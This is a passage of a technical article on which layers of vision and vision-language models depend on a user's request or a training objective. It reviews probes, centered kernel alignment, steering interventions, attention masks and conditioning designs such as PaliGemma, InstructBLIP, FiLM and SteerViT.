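# Where Goals Enter the Visual Processing of Neural Networks, and What This Means for Their Reports

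## Goals, layers and probes

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about a scene. Suppose two people upload the same picture of a kitchen shelf. The shelf holds a row of cups, a red tin, a bottle of bleach next to the cooking oil, and a knife whose blade sticks out over the edge. One person types "Describe this" and the other types "List the hazards". The pixels are identical but the answers will differ, so the two runs of the network must diverge somewhere between the pixels and the first word of the answer.

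How far we can trust the description depends on where the two runs diverge. If they diverge only at the end, when the network picks its words, then both answers draw on the same internal representation of the shelf and differ in which parts of it they include. If they diverge earlier, the request has changed the representation, and there is no special reason to treat the plain description as the neutral one. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth, partly because they use "goal" in two different senses.

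### Two kinds of goal

The training objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as the accuracy of class labels or the match between images and their captions. It acts through the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. A run-time goal is a task that a user gives to the trained network through an instruction, a question or a cue, such as "List the hazards". It enters as an additional input and does not change the weights.

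The question of which layers are goal-dependent therefore has two answers, one for run-time goals and one for training objectives, and they can differ completely. An image classifier that receives pixels and returns one of a thousand labels takes no request as input, so none of its layers can depend on a run-time goal, but its training objective can still affect them. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, with nine different loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors during training). They found consistent differences between the resulting networks only in the last third of the layers. All nine losses were used to train for the same task, naming the object in a photograph, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained for different tasks.

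The two questions also call for different comparisons. Varying the training objective requires training a second network, and the twelfth unit in one network need not correspond to the twelfth unit in the other. To vary the run-time goal, a researcher runs the same network twice, so each unit's activation in one run can be subtracted directly from its activation in the other.

### What the layers compute

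A layer is one step of a network's computation. It takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. That result is the layer's activity, or its representation of the input.

In a convolutional network, each layer slides small grids of weights across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so one grid responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. The next layer does the same to the previous layer's output, and its units cover a larger part of the image. When Zeiler and Fergus visualised an early convolutional classifier in 2014, they saw edges in the first layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms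 of networks.

A vision transformer begins by cutting the image into patches. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on VLMs, gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example, which would divide a photograph 224 pixels square into 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for its position. Each layer then mixes information between patches by self-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

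Here every patch contributes three vectors: a query (a row of $Q$), a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The match between one patch's query and a second patch's key determines how much of the second patch's value the first receives. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys, keeps the scores in a workable range. In a single layer, the patch that shows the knife's blade can take in information from any other patch, even one at the far end of the shelf, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers to combine information from patches that far apart.

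A VLM usually has three parts, described in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025). The vision encoder, often a vision transformer, turns pixels into vectors. The projector, usually a single linear layer, converts those vectors into the language model's format. The language model then receives them in one sequence with the words of the request and generates the answer piece by piece. Inside the language model, a vector that represents a patch of the image is called an image token. In this design the encoder receives only pixels, so the request first enters at the language model. There, a causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the request can alter the image tokens only if it comes before them.

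### Defining goal-dependence at a layer

Write $h_l(x,g)$ for the activity at layer $l$ when the network receives image $x$ and request $g$. To measure goal-dependence, hold the image fixed, change the request, and compare the difference with the one that two texts $c_1$ and $c_2$ produce when neither sets a goal:

$$\lVert h_l(x,g_1)-h_l(x,g_2)\rVert \quad\text{against}\quad \lVert h_l(x,c_1)-h_l(x,c_2)\rVert$$

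The layer is goal-dependent if the left-hand side is reliably larger than the right-hand side across many images. The right-hand side is necessary because, once text can reach a layer, any change of wording shifts the layer's activity a little. With the weights and the image fixed, a difference in activity between "Describe this" and "List the hazards" shows only that some text reached the layer. A fair control for the shelf would be a pair such as "The file is in colour" and "The picture is recent".

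Liu and colleagues placed text in front of the image and measured how well the image vectors inside one VLM supported various visual tasks. On a task that requires matching the parts of objects across photographs, the vectors scored 46.1 without any text and 46.5 with the object's correct name. An irrelevant sentence about croissants and tea lowered the score to 45.8, so the gain from the correct name was barely larger than the loss from irrelevant text. The effect was clearer for road scenes at night, where the vectors scored 63.4 without text, 68.2 with a correct description of the setting, and 63.2 with the croissant sentence. Even there, the text gave information about the picture and set no task, so the result shows that words can change image vectors but doesn't establish that a goal does.

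Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, addressed that gap with three control texts: an empty string, a true list of the objects in the image, and a list of objects absent from it. The true list matters most because it mentions everything a question might mention but contains no request.

The choice of tokens to compare also matters. Nobody disputes that the vectors for the words "describe" and "hazards" differ from the moment they enter the language model. The disagreement is about the difference at the image tokens, where a change that comes from a run-time goal is recoding. That change may be small in absolute terms. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of image tokens inside language models, found that they change little across layers. Their similarity to their starting vectors often stays above 0.8 through the middle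 layers, while for text tokens it often falls below 0.4 by the fourth layer. A small change can still decide an answer if it is in the right direction, so its size is a poor guide to its importance.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on one layer's activity to test whether they can read some fact from it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method. The network itself stays untouched. For many images the researcher records $h_l$ and fits weights $W$ and offsets $b$ so that

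$$\text{softmax}(Wh_l+b)$$

gives a high probability to the correct label, then measures the error on images left out of the fitting. Repeating this at each layer produces a curve. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for the class of the object in a photograph, the error fell from 99 percent on the input to 94 percent after the first block of layers and 31 percent after the last.

The curve falls because later layers make information about the picture easier for a linear classifier to read, not because they contain more of it. Each layer computes from the one before it and cannot add information about the image that was missing there. A request, however, comes from outside the image, and image tokens can carry information about it only after the text has reached them. This makes the probe a good detector of run-time goals if the researcher chooses the label well. In the kitchen shelf example,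 a probe for "this object is a knife" would probably succeed under both requests and so reveal nothing about either. "This is the object the question is about" is a better label because the picture alone cannot determine whether it is true.

Song and colleagues used a label of that kind. Their synthetic images each held three coloured shapes and came after a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?" They trained a separate probe for each layer to predict, from the image tokens at a shape's position, whether the question referred to that shape. With the question in place, accuracy was near chance (50 percent) in the first layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. With each of the three control texts, it stayed at chance in every layer, which indicates that the result depends on the goal.

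Another control checks whether the probe is learning the task itself rather than relying on the network's representation. Alain and Bengio found that even an untrained network with random weights cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8 to 2 percent, so a probe's success need not reflect anything the network has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed giving the probe a second task with arbitrary labels, which only the probe can learn. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one, and high selectivity indicates that the accuracy on the real task comes from the representation. A selective probe with a proper control condition shows that a fact is present and easy to read at a layer, but not that the network uses it.

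### Centered kernel alignment

A probe needs someone to name the fact in advance. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole representations without naming any. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing layers within and across networks. Feed the same $n$ images to both networks and record the activity in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Subtract the mean from every column. The linear version of CKA is then

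$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator grows when images that resemble one another in $X$ also resemble one another in $Y$. A value of 1 means that the pattern of resemblances is the same in both, so that one representation is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. A value of 0 means that no unit in one varies linearly with any unit in the other. Because rotation makes no difference, the measure works for networks whose units do not line up, which is why it suited the comparison of nine loss functions.

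CKA detects a run-time goal only if the goal changes which images resemble which. Suppose "List the hazards" adds the same vector to the activity for every image. Subtracting the column means removes that vector, so CKA is exactly 1, even though the activity for every image has changed and the answers may have changed too.

The standard version of CKA can also give high scores to random data when units far outnumber images, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. By an approximation they cite, two tables of random noise with 1,000 images and 100,000 units each would score about 0.99. They recommend a debiased version, which stays near 0 for noise, along with a control that shuffles the images. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, reports that CKA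 stayed high in one test after removing components had reduced a model's accuracy by more than 15 percent, and that it can change when a model is altered in ways that don't affect its function. A CKA score can show that two layers organise a set of images alike or differently, but not what the difference is or whether the output depends on it.

### Interventions

Probes and CKA measure a network's activity without changing it, so they can't show whether a difference in that activity affects the answer. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the activity partway through a run and record what happens to the answer.

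Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activity or subtracts it. Song and colleagues made a steering vector for "this object is the relevant one" by running each image under two prompts that differed only in which object was relevant, subtracting one set of activity from the other, and averaging over images. When the model was asked how many green shapes were in an image that had only one, adding the vector to the tokens of a blue cross could change the answer from 1 to 2. Steering succeeded about 60 percent of the time on counting and nearly 100 percent on the other tasks. On the kitchen shelf, the equivalent would be to add the vector to the tokens of the red tin and check whether the model lists the tin among the hazards.

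Steering also needs a control, because a vector can produce the expected answer just by disrupting the model's representations. In the same experiments, sufficiently strong random vectors sometimes changed a count of 1 to 0, or a "yes" to a "no", presumably by damaging the representation of the object. The researchers therefore excluded any strength at which random vectors began to have these effects.

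In swapping, a researcher takes activity from one run and inserts it into another at the same layer. For example, they could insert the image-token activity from the "List the hazards" run into the "Describe this" run. If the description then focused on the knife and the bleach, the image tokens must have carried some of the goal. If the description didn't change, that would suggest that the goal acts through other tokens or at other layers.

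Freezing a token keeps its value fixed from a chosen layer onward. When Song and colleagues froze the tokens of the object the model was asked about, the model's preference for that object's colour over another's weakened, even when the freeze began in the last layers. Later processing at those positions therefore contributes to the answer. But freezing stops all later processing there, whether or not the goal drives it, so the test does not show that the whole effect comes from the goal.

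A successful intervention shows that a piece of activity can change the answer. It does not prove that the network relies on the same route when nobody interferes, since the edit may push the activity into a state that no ordinary input produces. It also does not always show where the effect occurs. Song and colleagues steered blocks of fifteen consecutive layers at a time and kept the block that worked best. This is good evidence that the vector matters, but much weaker evidence about which layer it matters at.

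## Which layers a goal can reach in each network design

A run-time goal can affect a layer only if the network has a path that carries information from the request to that layer. Without one, the wiring alone guarantees that the layer responds to any given image in the same way under "Describe this" and "List the hazards". A path makes it possible for the layer to depend on the goal, but how much the network uses the path depends on training. Designs differ mainly in the earliest point that the request can affect: the language model, the connector before it, the vision encoder, or the pixels.

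### Token order under a causal mask

In the usual VLM, a request enters at the language model, after every layer of the vision encoder. What it can reach there depends on token order. The tables below use an image of four tokens, p1 to p4, and the request "List the hazards", with one token per word. Each row is a token that a layer updates, and a 1 marks a token that the update can draw on. The last two columns show whether the request can reach an image token within one layer and within two.

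With the image first, the causal mask is:

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | List | the | hazards | After one layer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| **p2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| **p3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| **p4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| **List** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
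| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| **hazards** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |

Where the image rows meet the request columns there are only zeros, and adding layers does not change that. To see why, group the tokens into image and text and write the mask in blocks:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A&0\\B&C\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^2=\begin{pmatrix}A^2&0\\BA+CB&C^2\end{pmatrix}$$

A nonzero entry in $M^L$ means that information can pass from the column's token to the row's token within $L$ layers. The zero block stays zero in every power of $M$, so the request cannot reach the image tokens in any layer. This would hold even if every image token could receive information from every other image token, because that changes only $A$.

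With the text first, the mask is:

| | List | the | hazards | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | After one layer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **List** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **hazards** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **p1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| **p2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| **p3** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
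| **p4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

With the request first, every image token can draw on every word in the first layer. The second layer adds no new connections, but it gives the image tokens more context. In the first layer, the vector for "hazards" represents only that word. By the second, it has drawn on "List", so the image tokens can receive something closer to the whole phrase. The request still cannot affect the vision encoder, so this order cannot recover a detail the encoder missed.

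In an image-first VLM, the request can affect processing from the first layer of the language model, but only at the text positions. There, the query vector of "hazards" can match the key vectors of the knife's tokens, and attention then brings their values into the word's position. As Liu and colleagues explain, the model can compute the keys and values of the image tokens once and store them, because nothing later in the sequence affects them. A second question about the shelf would use the same stored vectors.

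*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) says that most current VLMs use this order, and concludes that the image tokens "encode only information available from the image".

### System prompts and agents

That conclusion holds for a question that follows the image, but other text may come before the image. A system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions for a conversation, usually precedes every image the user uploads, as does anything the user typed in earlier turns. For example, a user might write "I'm checking this kitchen for hazards" and upload the photograph in the next message with the words "Describe this". The image tokens can draw on the earlier sentence, even though the user now asks only for a description.

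The same reasoning applies to agents, which carry out a task over many steps. An agent that books train tickets, for example, may receive a new screenshot of the website after each click. If the task comes first in the sequence, a causal mask allows the tokens of the first screenshot to depend on the task, and those of the second to depend on the task, the first screenshot and the click. An ordinary VLM can therefore have goal-dependent image tokens at every step.

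This is an inference from the mask. Song and colleagues' experiments, which placed a question before a picture, indicate that trained models can use such a path, but they don't show how strong its effect is across a long run of screenshots. The path disappears if the software discards the history and builds a new prompt for each screenshot, with the image before the task.

### Masks that join the image and the prompt

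A designer can also let the image tokens draw on the text without moving it, by changing the mask. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) does this in an open VLM of the same name. The model's sequence is an image (256 tokens at the lowest resolution), then a prompt, then the answer. Every image and prompt token can draw on every other, and the causal mask applies only to the answer. In the four-token example, the zero block becomes a block of ones, although the image still comes first.

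Beyer and colleagues say they chose this design so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task and update their representation. The prompts they used in training often state a run-time goal directly, such as "ocr" to read the text in the picture, or "detect" followed by the name of an object to locate it.

Two versions trained to test the design extended the causal mask, one to the prompt and the other to the image tokens as well. Both worked, but after further training on downstream tasks they performed clearly worse on average than the original design. This supports the idea that the path from the prompt to the image tokens helps. However, extending the mask to the prompt not only cut off that path but also stopped earlier words of the prompt from drawing on later ones, and either effect could explain some of the loss.

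The paths a goal can take through a model depend on the input format as well as the architecture. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a study of VLMs as robot controllers, used PaliGemma but put only the camera image in the unmasked block. It put the instruction, such as "pick up cube", in the part with the causal mask, so the instruction could not reach the image tokens, although the same architecture allows this with a different input format.

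*LaViDa* (2025) applies a joint mask to a diffusion language model, which fills in a blanked-out answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Such models usually let every token draw on every other, so the image tokens could depend on the half-finished answer as well as on the prompt. When the model runs, LaViDa lets the image tokens draw on the prompt but not on the answer. It does this so that the keys and values of the image tokens, which number more than 900 per picture, can be stored between passes instead of recomputed.

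### Connectors that read the instruction

PaliGemma's language model starts from the same image vectors whatever the prompt, and the prompt changes them afterwards, whereas InstructBLIP's image vectors already depend on the instruction when they reach the language model. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) places a small transformer called a Q-Former between the vision encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has a fixed number of learned query vectors, which exchange information with the words of the instruction through self-attention. They also collect information from the encoder's output through cross-attention, in which one set of vectors draws on another. The language model receives only the resulting vectors and the instruction.

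The image encoder never receives text, so its layers cannot depend on the instruction. The instruction can first influence visual processing in the Q-Former, and that influence can continue through every layer of the language model. A causal mask in the language model can't remove it, because the visual vectors already carry the instruction's effect when they enter.

Dai and colleagues measured what the path contributes by training a version whose Q-Former did not receive the instruction. Accuracy fell on all five held-out datasets reported for this test, with both language models they tried. With FlanT5-XL, accuracy on science questions with pictures fell from 70.4 to 63.4 percent. With Vicuna-7B, accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 52.2 to 36.8 percent, but on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, it fell only from 49.2 to 48.2 percent. Since the language model received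 the instruction in both versions, giving it to the Q-Former as well probably helps by improving which visual details the Q-Former selects.

Unlike a joint mask, selection can keep visual information from reaching the language model. If the Q-Former leaves out the red tin when the instruction is "List the hazards", the language model has no other source of information about it. Answering a follow-up question about the tin would require another pass through the Q-Former.

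### Scaling and shifting visual features

Before VLMs took their present form, researchers had already built networks in which a question changes the vision encoder itself. de Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Modulating early visual processing by language*, started from a trained ResNet-50. Each of its convolutional filters produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Batch normalisation rescales each map $F_c$ with a mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ estimated over many images, then multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma_c$ and adds a learned shift $\beta_c$. In conditional batch normalisation, the question $q$ adjusts both numbers:

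$$\hat F_c=(\gamma_c+\Delta\gamma_c(q))\,\frac{F_c-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_c+\Delta\beta_c(q)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A recurrent network turns the question into a vector, and small networks use that vector to predict $\Delta\gamma_c$ and $\Delta\beta_c$. The original weights of ResNet-50 stay fixed. The question can amplify a feature map, reverse its sign or switch it off, but the same scaling and shift apply at every position in the map.

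ResNet-50 has an initial convolution followed by four stages, each containing several blocks of layers. De Vries and colleagues applied the method to different sets of stages and tested the results on VQA, a set of open questions about photographs, and GuessWhat?!, in which the network answers yes-or-no questions about one object in a scene.

| Stages adjusted by the question | VQA accuracy (%) | GuessWhat?! error (%) |
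|---|---|---|
| None | 56.12 | 29.92 |
| 4 | 57.68 | 26.42 |
| 3–4 | 58.29 | 25.24 |
| 2–4 | 58.32 | 25.31 |
| All | 58.56 | 25.06 |

In the first row, the question still enters the system, but only after the encoder's last stage. Adjusting stage 4 alone gives about two-thirds of the total gain on VQA and nearly three-quarters on GuessWhat?!. Adding the first two stages to the last two improves the scores by only 0.27 and 0.18 points. De Vries and colleagues conclude that adjusting every stage is important for the best performance. The table gives much stronger evidence for adjusting the later stages than the early ones, particularly because it doesn't report variation between training runs.

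A separate comparison shows that using the question improves accuracy beyond the effect of extra training. On a different split of the VQA data, the baseline scored 58.05 percent. Retraining the scales and shifts without the question raised this to 58.98 percent, and setting them based on the question raised it to 60.82 percent.

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, separated the scale and shift from batch normalisation:

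$$\text{FiLM}(F_c)=\gamma_c(q)\,F_c+\beta_c(q)$$

Attention weights that researchers add to convolutional networks also multiply feature maps. In the FiLM network, a feature extractor first processes the image without receiving any text. Four blocks with FiLM layers then process the extractor's output, so the question can reach those blocks and the final classifier but not the extractor. The network correctly answered 97.7 percent of questions on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with questions that require several steps of reasoning.

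The learned scales show how strongly a question can affect the feature maps. They ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at zero, which means that many questions switch off whole feature maps, and 36 percent of the scales were negative. When Perez and colleagues replaced the scales in a trained network with their average values, accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points. Doing the same with the shifts lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point.

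They also trained versions with fewer FiLM layers. When the question entered only at the first of the four blocks, accuracy was 97.3 percent, about the same as with all four. With no FiLM layers, it was 21.4 percent. A single entry point was enough because the later blocks compute from activity that the question has already changed. A goal can therefore reach every layer after its entry point, including those with no direct input from the text.

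CLEVR scenes contain a few simple shapes, so they may not reveal a need for the goal to enter at earlier layers. *Modulating Bottom-Up and Top-Down Visual Processing via Language-Conditional Filters* (2020) found a greater benefit from earlier entry on two other tasks. Its network has one branch that builds up features from the pixels and another that works back down from high-level features. Letting language set filters in the first branch improved performance considerably. The paper suggests this is because words must connect with low-level cues.

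### Text inside a vision transformer

Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, gave text a path into a vision transformer. Their system, SteerViT, usually starts from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They kept its weights fixed and added a cross-attention layer to every other block, six in a network of twelve. In these layers each image patch supplies a query and each token of a short text supplies a key and a value. If $Z^{(l)}$ is the patch activity at layer $l$ and $\hat Z^{(l)}$ is what the patches collect from the text, the result is

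$$Z^{(l+1)}=Z^{(l)}+\tanh(\alpha_l)\,\hat Z^{(l)}$$

The learned number $\alpha_l$ acts as a gate. It starts at zero, and because $\tanh(0)=0$, the network is at first identical to the original encoder. The network is then trained to mark the patches that a phrase refers to, which opens the gates as far as the text helps with that task.

Ruthardt and colleagues tested SteerViT on photographs of six kinds of scene, such as kitchens and parks. They used an image editor to add one of five small objects to each picture. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, the network had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among 495 candidates. DINOv2's features mostly reflect the scene as a whole, so it succeeded only 43.7 percent of the time, where chance was 20 percent. SteerViT, given a text description of the object, reached 96.0 percent. It received the same text with every image, so the text alone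 could not identify the right ones. When the text named a different object, accuracy fell by 48.3 percentage points.

The result shows that a goal can reorganise an encoder's output, but most of the effect on this test did not require early layers. A version that added the text only after DINOv2's final layer reached 93.3 percent. Early entry made a larger difference in two other cases:

- On a test of recognising one particular object, such as a specific person's mug among other mugs, early entry scored 58.1 and late entry 36.6.
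- With MAE, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, early entry scored 74.9 percent on the scene test and late entry 41.0.

Early entry lowered accuracy on fine-grained classification from the original DINOv2's 89.0 percent to 87.7, while late entry raised it to 91.8. Reducing all the gates to 60 percent of their learned strength gave a better balance, with overall feature quality slightly above the original's.

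The team then compared the activity in each block with the original encoder's activity on the same image. In the DINOv2 version, the activity stayed close to the original until the final blocks, where it diverged sharply. In a version built on SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, the activity differed most in the middle blocks and became similar again near the end. The text therefore affected the two versions at different blocks, even though their wiring was the same. The comparison is between text and no text, so it doesn't show how much of the difference at each block comes from the particular object named.

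### Cropping and zooming

A goal can also act before the first layer, by changing which pixels the network receives. Some systems first process the whole picture at low resolution, then select a region that seems relevant to the question, crop and enlarge it, and send it through the encoder. On the kitchen shelf, "List the hazards" might lead to a close-up of the blade, and "What brand is the oil?" to a close-up of the label.

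If $x$ is the photograph and $r(x,g)$ is the region chosen under request $g$, the activity at encoder layer $l$ is $h_l(r(x,g))$. Every encoder layer can then depend on the goal, even though the encoder receives no text. In GuessWhat?!, de Vries and colleagues cropped each scene to the object assigned in the game and enlarged the crop, so assigning a different object in the same scene gave the encoder a different picture. Cutting every image into the same grid of tiles does not make the encoder's activity depend on the goal, because the request does not affect where the cuts fall.

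Enlarging a region can change the answer a great deal. PaliGemma's score on questions about scanned documents rose from 43.7 with images 224 pixels wide to 84.8 with images 896 pixels wide. Beyer and colleagues also shrank images to 224 pixels and then enlarged them to 448, which adds image tokens but no detail. This gave about half of the improvement on tasks that benefit from higher resolution. Zooming in might therefore help even where the original photograph contains no finer detail, because the region then takes up more tokens.

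If the model requests a crop partway through its answer, the new image tokens come after the request in the sequence. The goal can affect these tokens both through the choice of pixels and inside the language model, where a causal mask lets them attend to earlier text.

### Designs in use in 2026

According to Veikherman and colleagues, the image-first design with a text-free encoder remains the most common among open models. They studied two examples, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ruthardt and colleagues place the newer Qwen3-VL in the same broad family because its text and image first interact inside the language model. For any open model, a researcher can check the mask, the prompt format and the code that prepares the images. The robot controllers built on PaliGemma show that all three checks are necessary.

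Developers of closed models generally don't publish these details. A user can choose whether to put the text or the image first in a request, but usually cannot see the order in which the company's software passes them to the model, the full system prompt, or any crops made of the image. Comparing the answers from the two orders would not reveal the design either, because moving the text in front of the image could alter the answer in two ways. It may give the image tokens access to the request, but under a causal mask it also removes the request tokens' access to the image.

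## The view that visual features are general and goals act late

On this view, a network builds one general record of an image, and a goal determines only which parts of the record the network uses. A plain description of the kitchen shelf and a list of its hazards would draw on the same record, though the description might leave things out. Some philosophers similarly hold that human perception is encapsulated from the perceiver's beliefs and aims.

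The main argument for this view is efficiency. Edges, textures and surfaces appear in nearly every picture and matter for nearly every task, so if a network can compute them once and reuse them, computing them differently for each goal has little benefit. Image-first VLMs already reuse one stored set of image tokens for every later question.

If the view is right, networks trained on different objectives should have similar early layers and differ mainly near the output. In a VLM, a question should change how the text tokens use the image tokens, but not the image tokens themselves.

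### Training objectives and the last layers

When networks learn from photographs, their first layers nearly always develop detectors for edges and blobs of colour, even if their training objectives differ. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how far up the network features remain general. They split ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, into two random halves of 500 classes each. After training an eight-layer network on one half, they froze its first few layers and trained new layers above them on the other half.

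Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, but freezing more layers lowered accuracy. Freezing the middle layers lowered accuracy even when the new layers trained on the original classes, so specialisation could not be the only cause. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and the new layers couldn't relearn this adaptation. Specialisation accounted for most of the drop in accuracy only at layers 6 and 7.

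Yosinski and colleagues changed the classes, whereas Kornblith and colleagues kept the classes and changed the loss function. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine losses. The standard one, softmax cross-entropy, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and $c$ is the correct class. The loss falls as the correct class's share of the total rises. The other eight modify this formula or replace it:

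| Loss | How it scores the network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Cars, fixed features (%) | Cars, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Formula above | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | Softmax, with part of the target spread over all classes | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid | A separate yes-or-no score for each class | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
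| Dropout | Softmax, with random units in the last hidden layer switched off | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 91.2 |
| Logit normalisation | Softmax, with the list of scores rescaled to a set length | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 91.2 |
| Extra weight penalty | Softmax, plus a penalty on large weights in the final layer | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 91.5 |
| Logit penalty | Softmax, plus a penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 91.2 |
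| Cosine softmax | Softmax, with scores based on the angle between vectors | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | Squared distance from a target score for each class | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

To find where the networks differed, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA between the layers of 18 of the networks, two for each loss. Even softmax networks don't match exactly when they start from different random weights, so pairs of them served as a baseline. Changing the loss made a consistent difference beyond that baseline only in the last third of the network, from about block 13. The share of units with nonzero activity was also broadly similar across losses through the first three of ResNet-50's four stages, but in the last hidden layer it was 92.8 percent for softmax and below 25 percent for cosine softmax, squared error and logit normalisation.

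The two Stanford Cars columns show how these late differences affect accuracy on a new task, classifying photographs of cars by model. For the fixed-features column, the researchers froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its last hidden layer. Accuracy was 60.3 percent for softmax, 36.7 percent for cosine softmax and 15.3 percent for squared error, although all three networks were about equally accurate on ImageNet. For the fine-tuning column, they continued training all the weights on the new task, and the same three networks scored 91.3, 91.3 and 91.4 percent.

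Class separation helps explain the loss of accuracy with fixed features. It is defined as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between two images of the same class in the last hidden layer, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. The value approaches 1 as the images in each class collapse towards a single point. If two car models have the same ImageNet label, a loss that increases separation pushes their vectors together, and a classifier of car models needs the difference that this removes. Across the nine losses, greater separation went with lower average accuracy on new tasks (a rank correlation of −0.93).

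An experiment with cosine softmax alone strengthens the evidence for the link. This loss divides the scores by a number called the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 percent but lowered accuracy on Cars with fixed features from 45.1 to 25.7 percent. An objective that acts only in the late layers can therefore remove useful detail from the network's output without changing its accuracy on the task it was trained for.

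Fine-tuning appears to recover that detail. Averaged over the eight new datasets, networks trained with the nine losses reached between 85.1 and 86.4 percent after fine-tuning. The recovery was incomplete on one set of scene photographs, where cosine softmax reached 56.9 percent and softmax 63.4 percent. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that the detail is recovered because the losses change mainly the late layers, which fine-tuning rewrites anyway. The recovery fits the idea of a shared record in the earlier layers, but it is weaker evidence than the CKA comparison, because fine-tuning can alter every layer and so could also make up for early differences.

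The larger limitation is that all nine losses train a network for the same ImageNet task. The experiment shows that the layers before block 13 depend little on which of these losses is used, but a network trained to judge distances might still develop different layers. Yosinski and colleagues also compared only object-naming tasks, and even there, features transferred less well as the two sets of classes became less alike.

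### Image tokens that settle early

For run-time goals, the best evidence for a general record is how little the image tokens seem to need further processing inside the language model. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, studied three families of VLMs with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how the image tokens and text tokens change from layer to layer in three ways:

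- Matrix entropy measures how evenly the tokens' activity spreads over different directions.
- Intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many independent directions are needed to describe local variation among the tokens.
- Trajectory curvature is the average angle between a token's change at one layer and its change at the next.

On all three measures, the image tokens adjusted briefly in the early layers and then settled, while the text tokens kept changing throughout the network.

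A stable measure does not guarantee stable content. Matrix entropy, for instance, is

$$S=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

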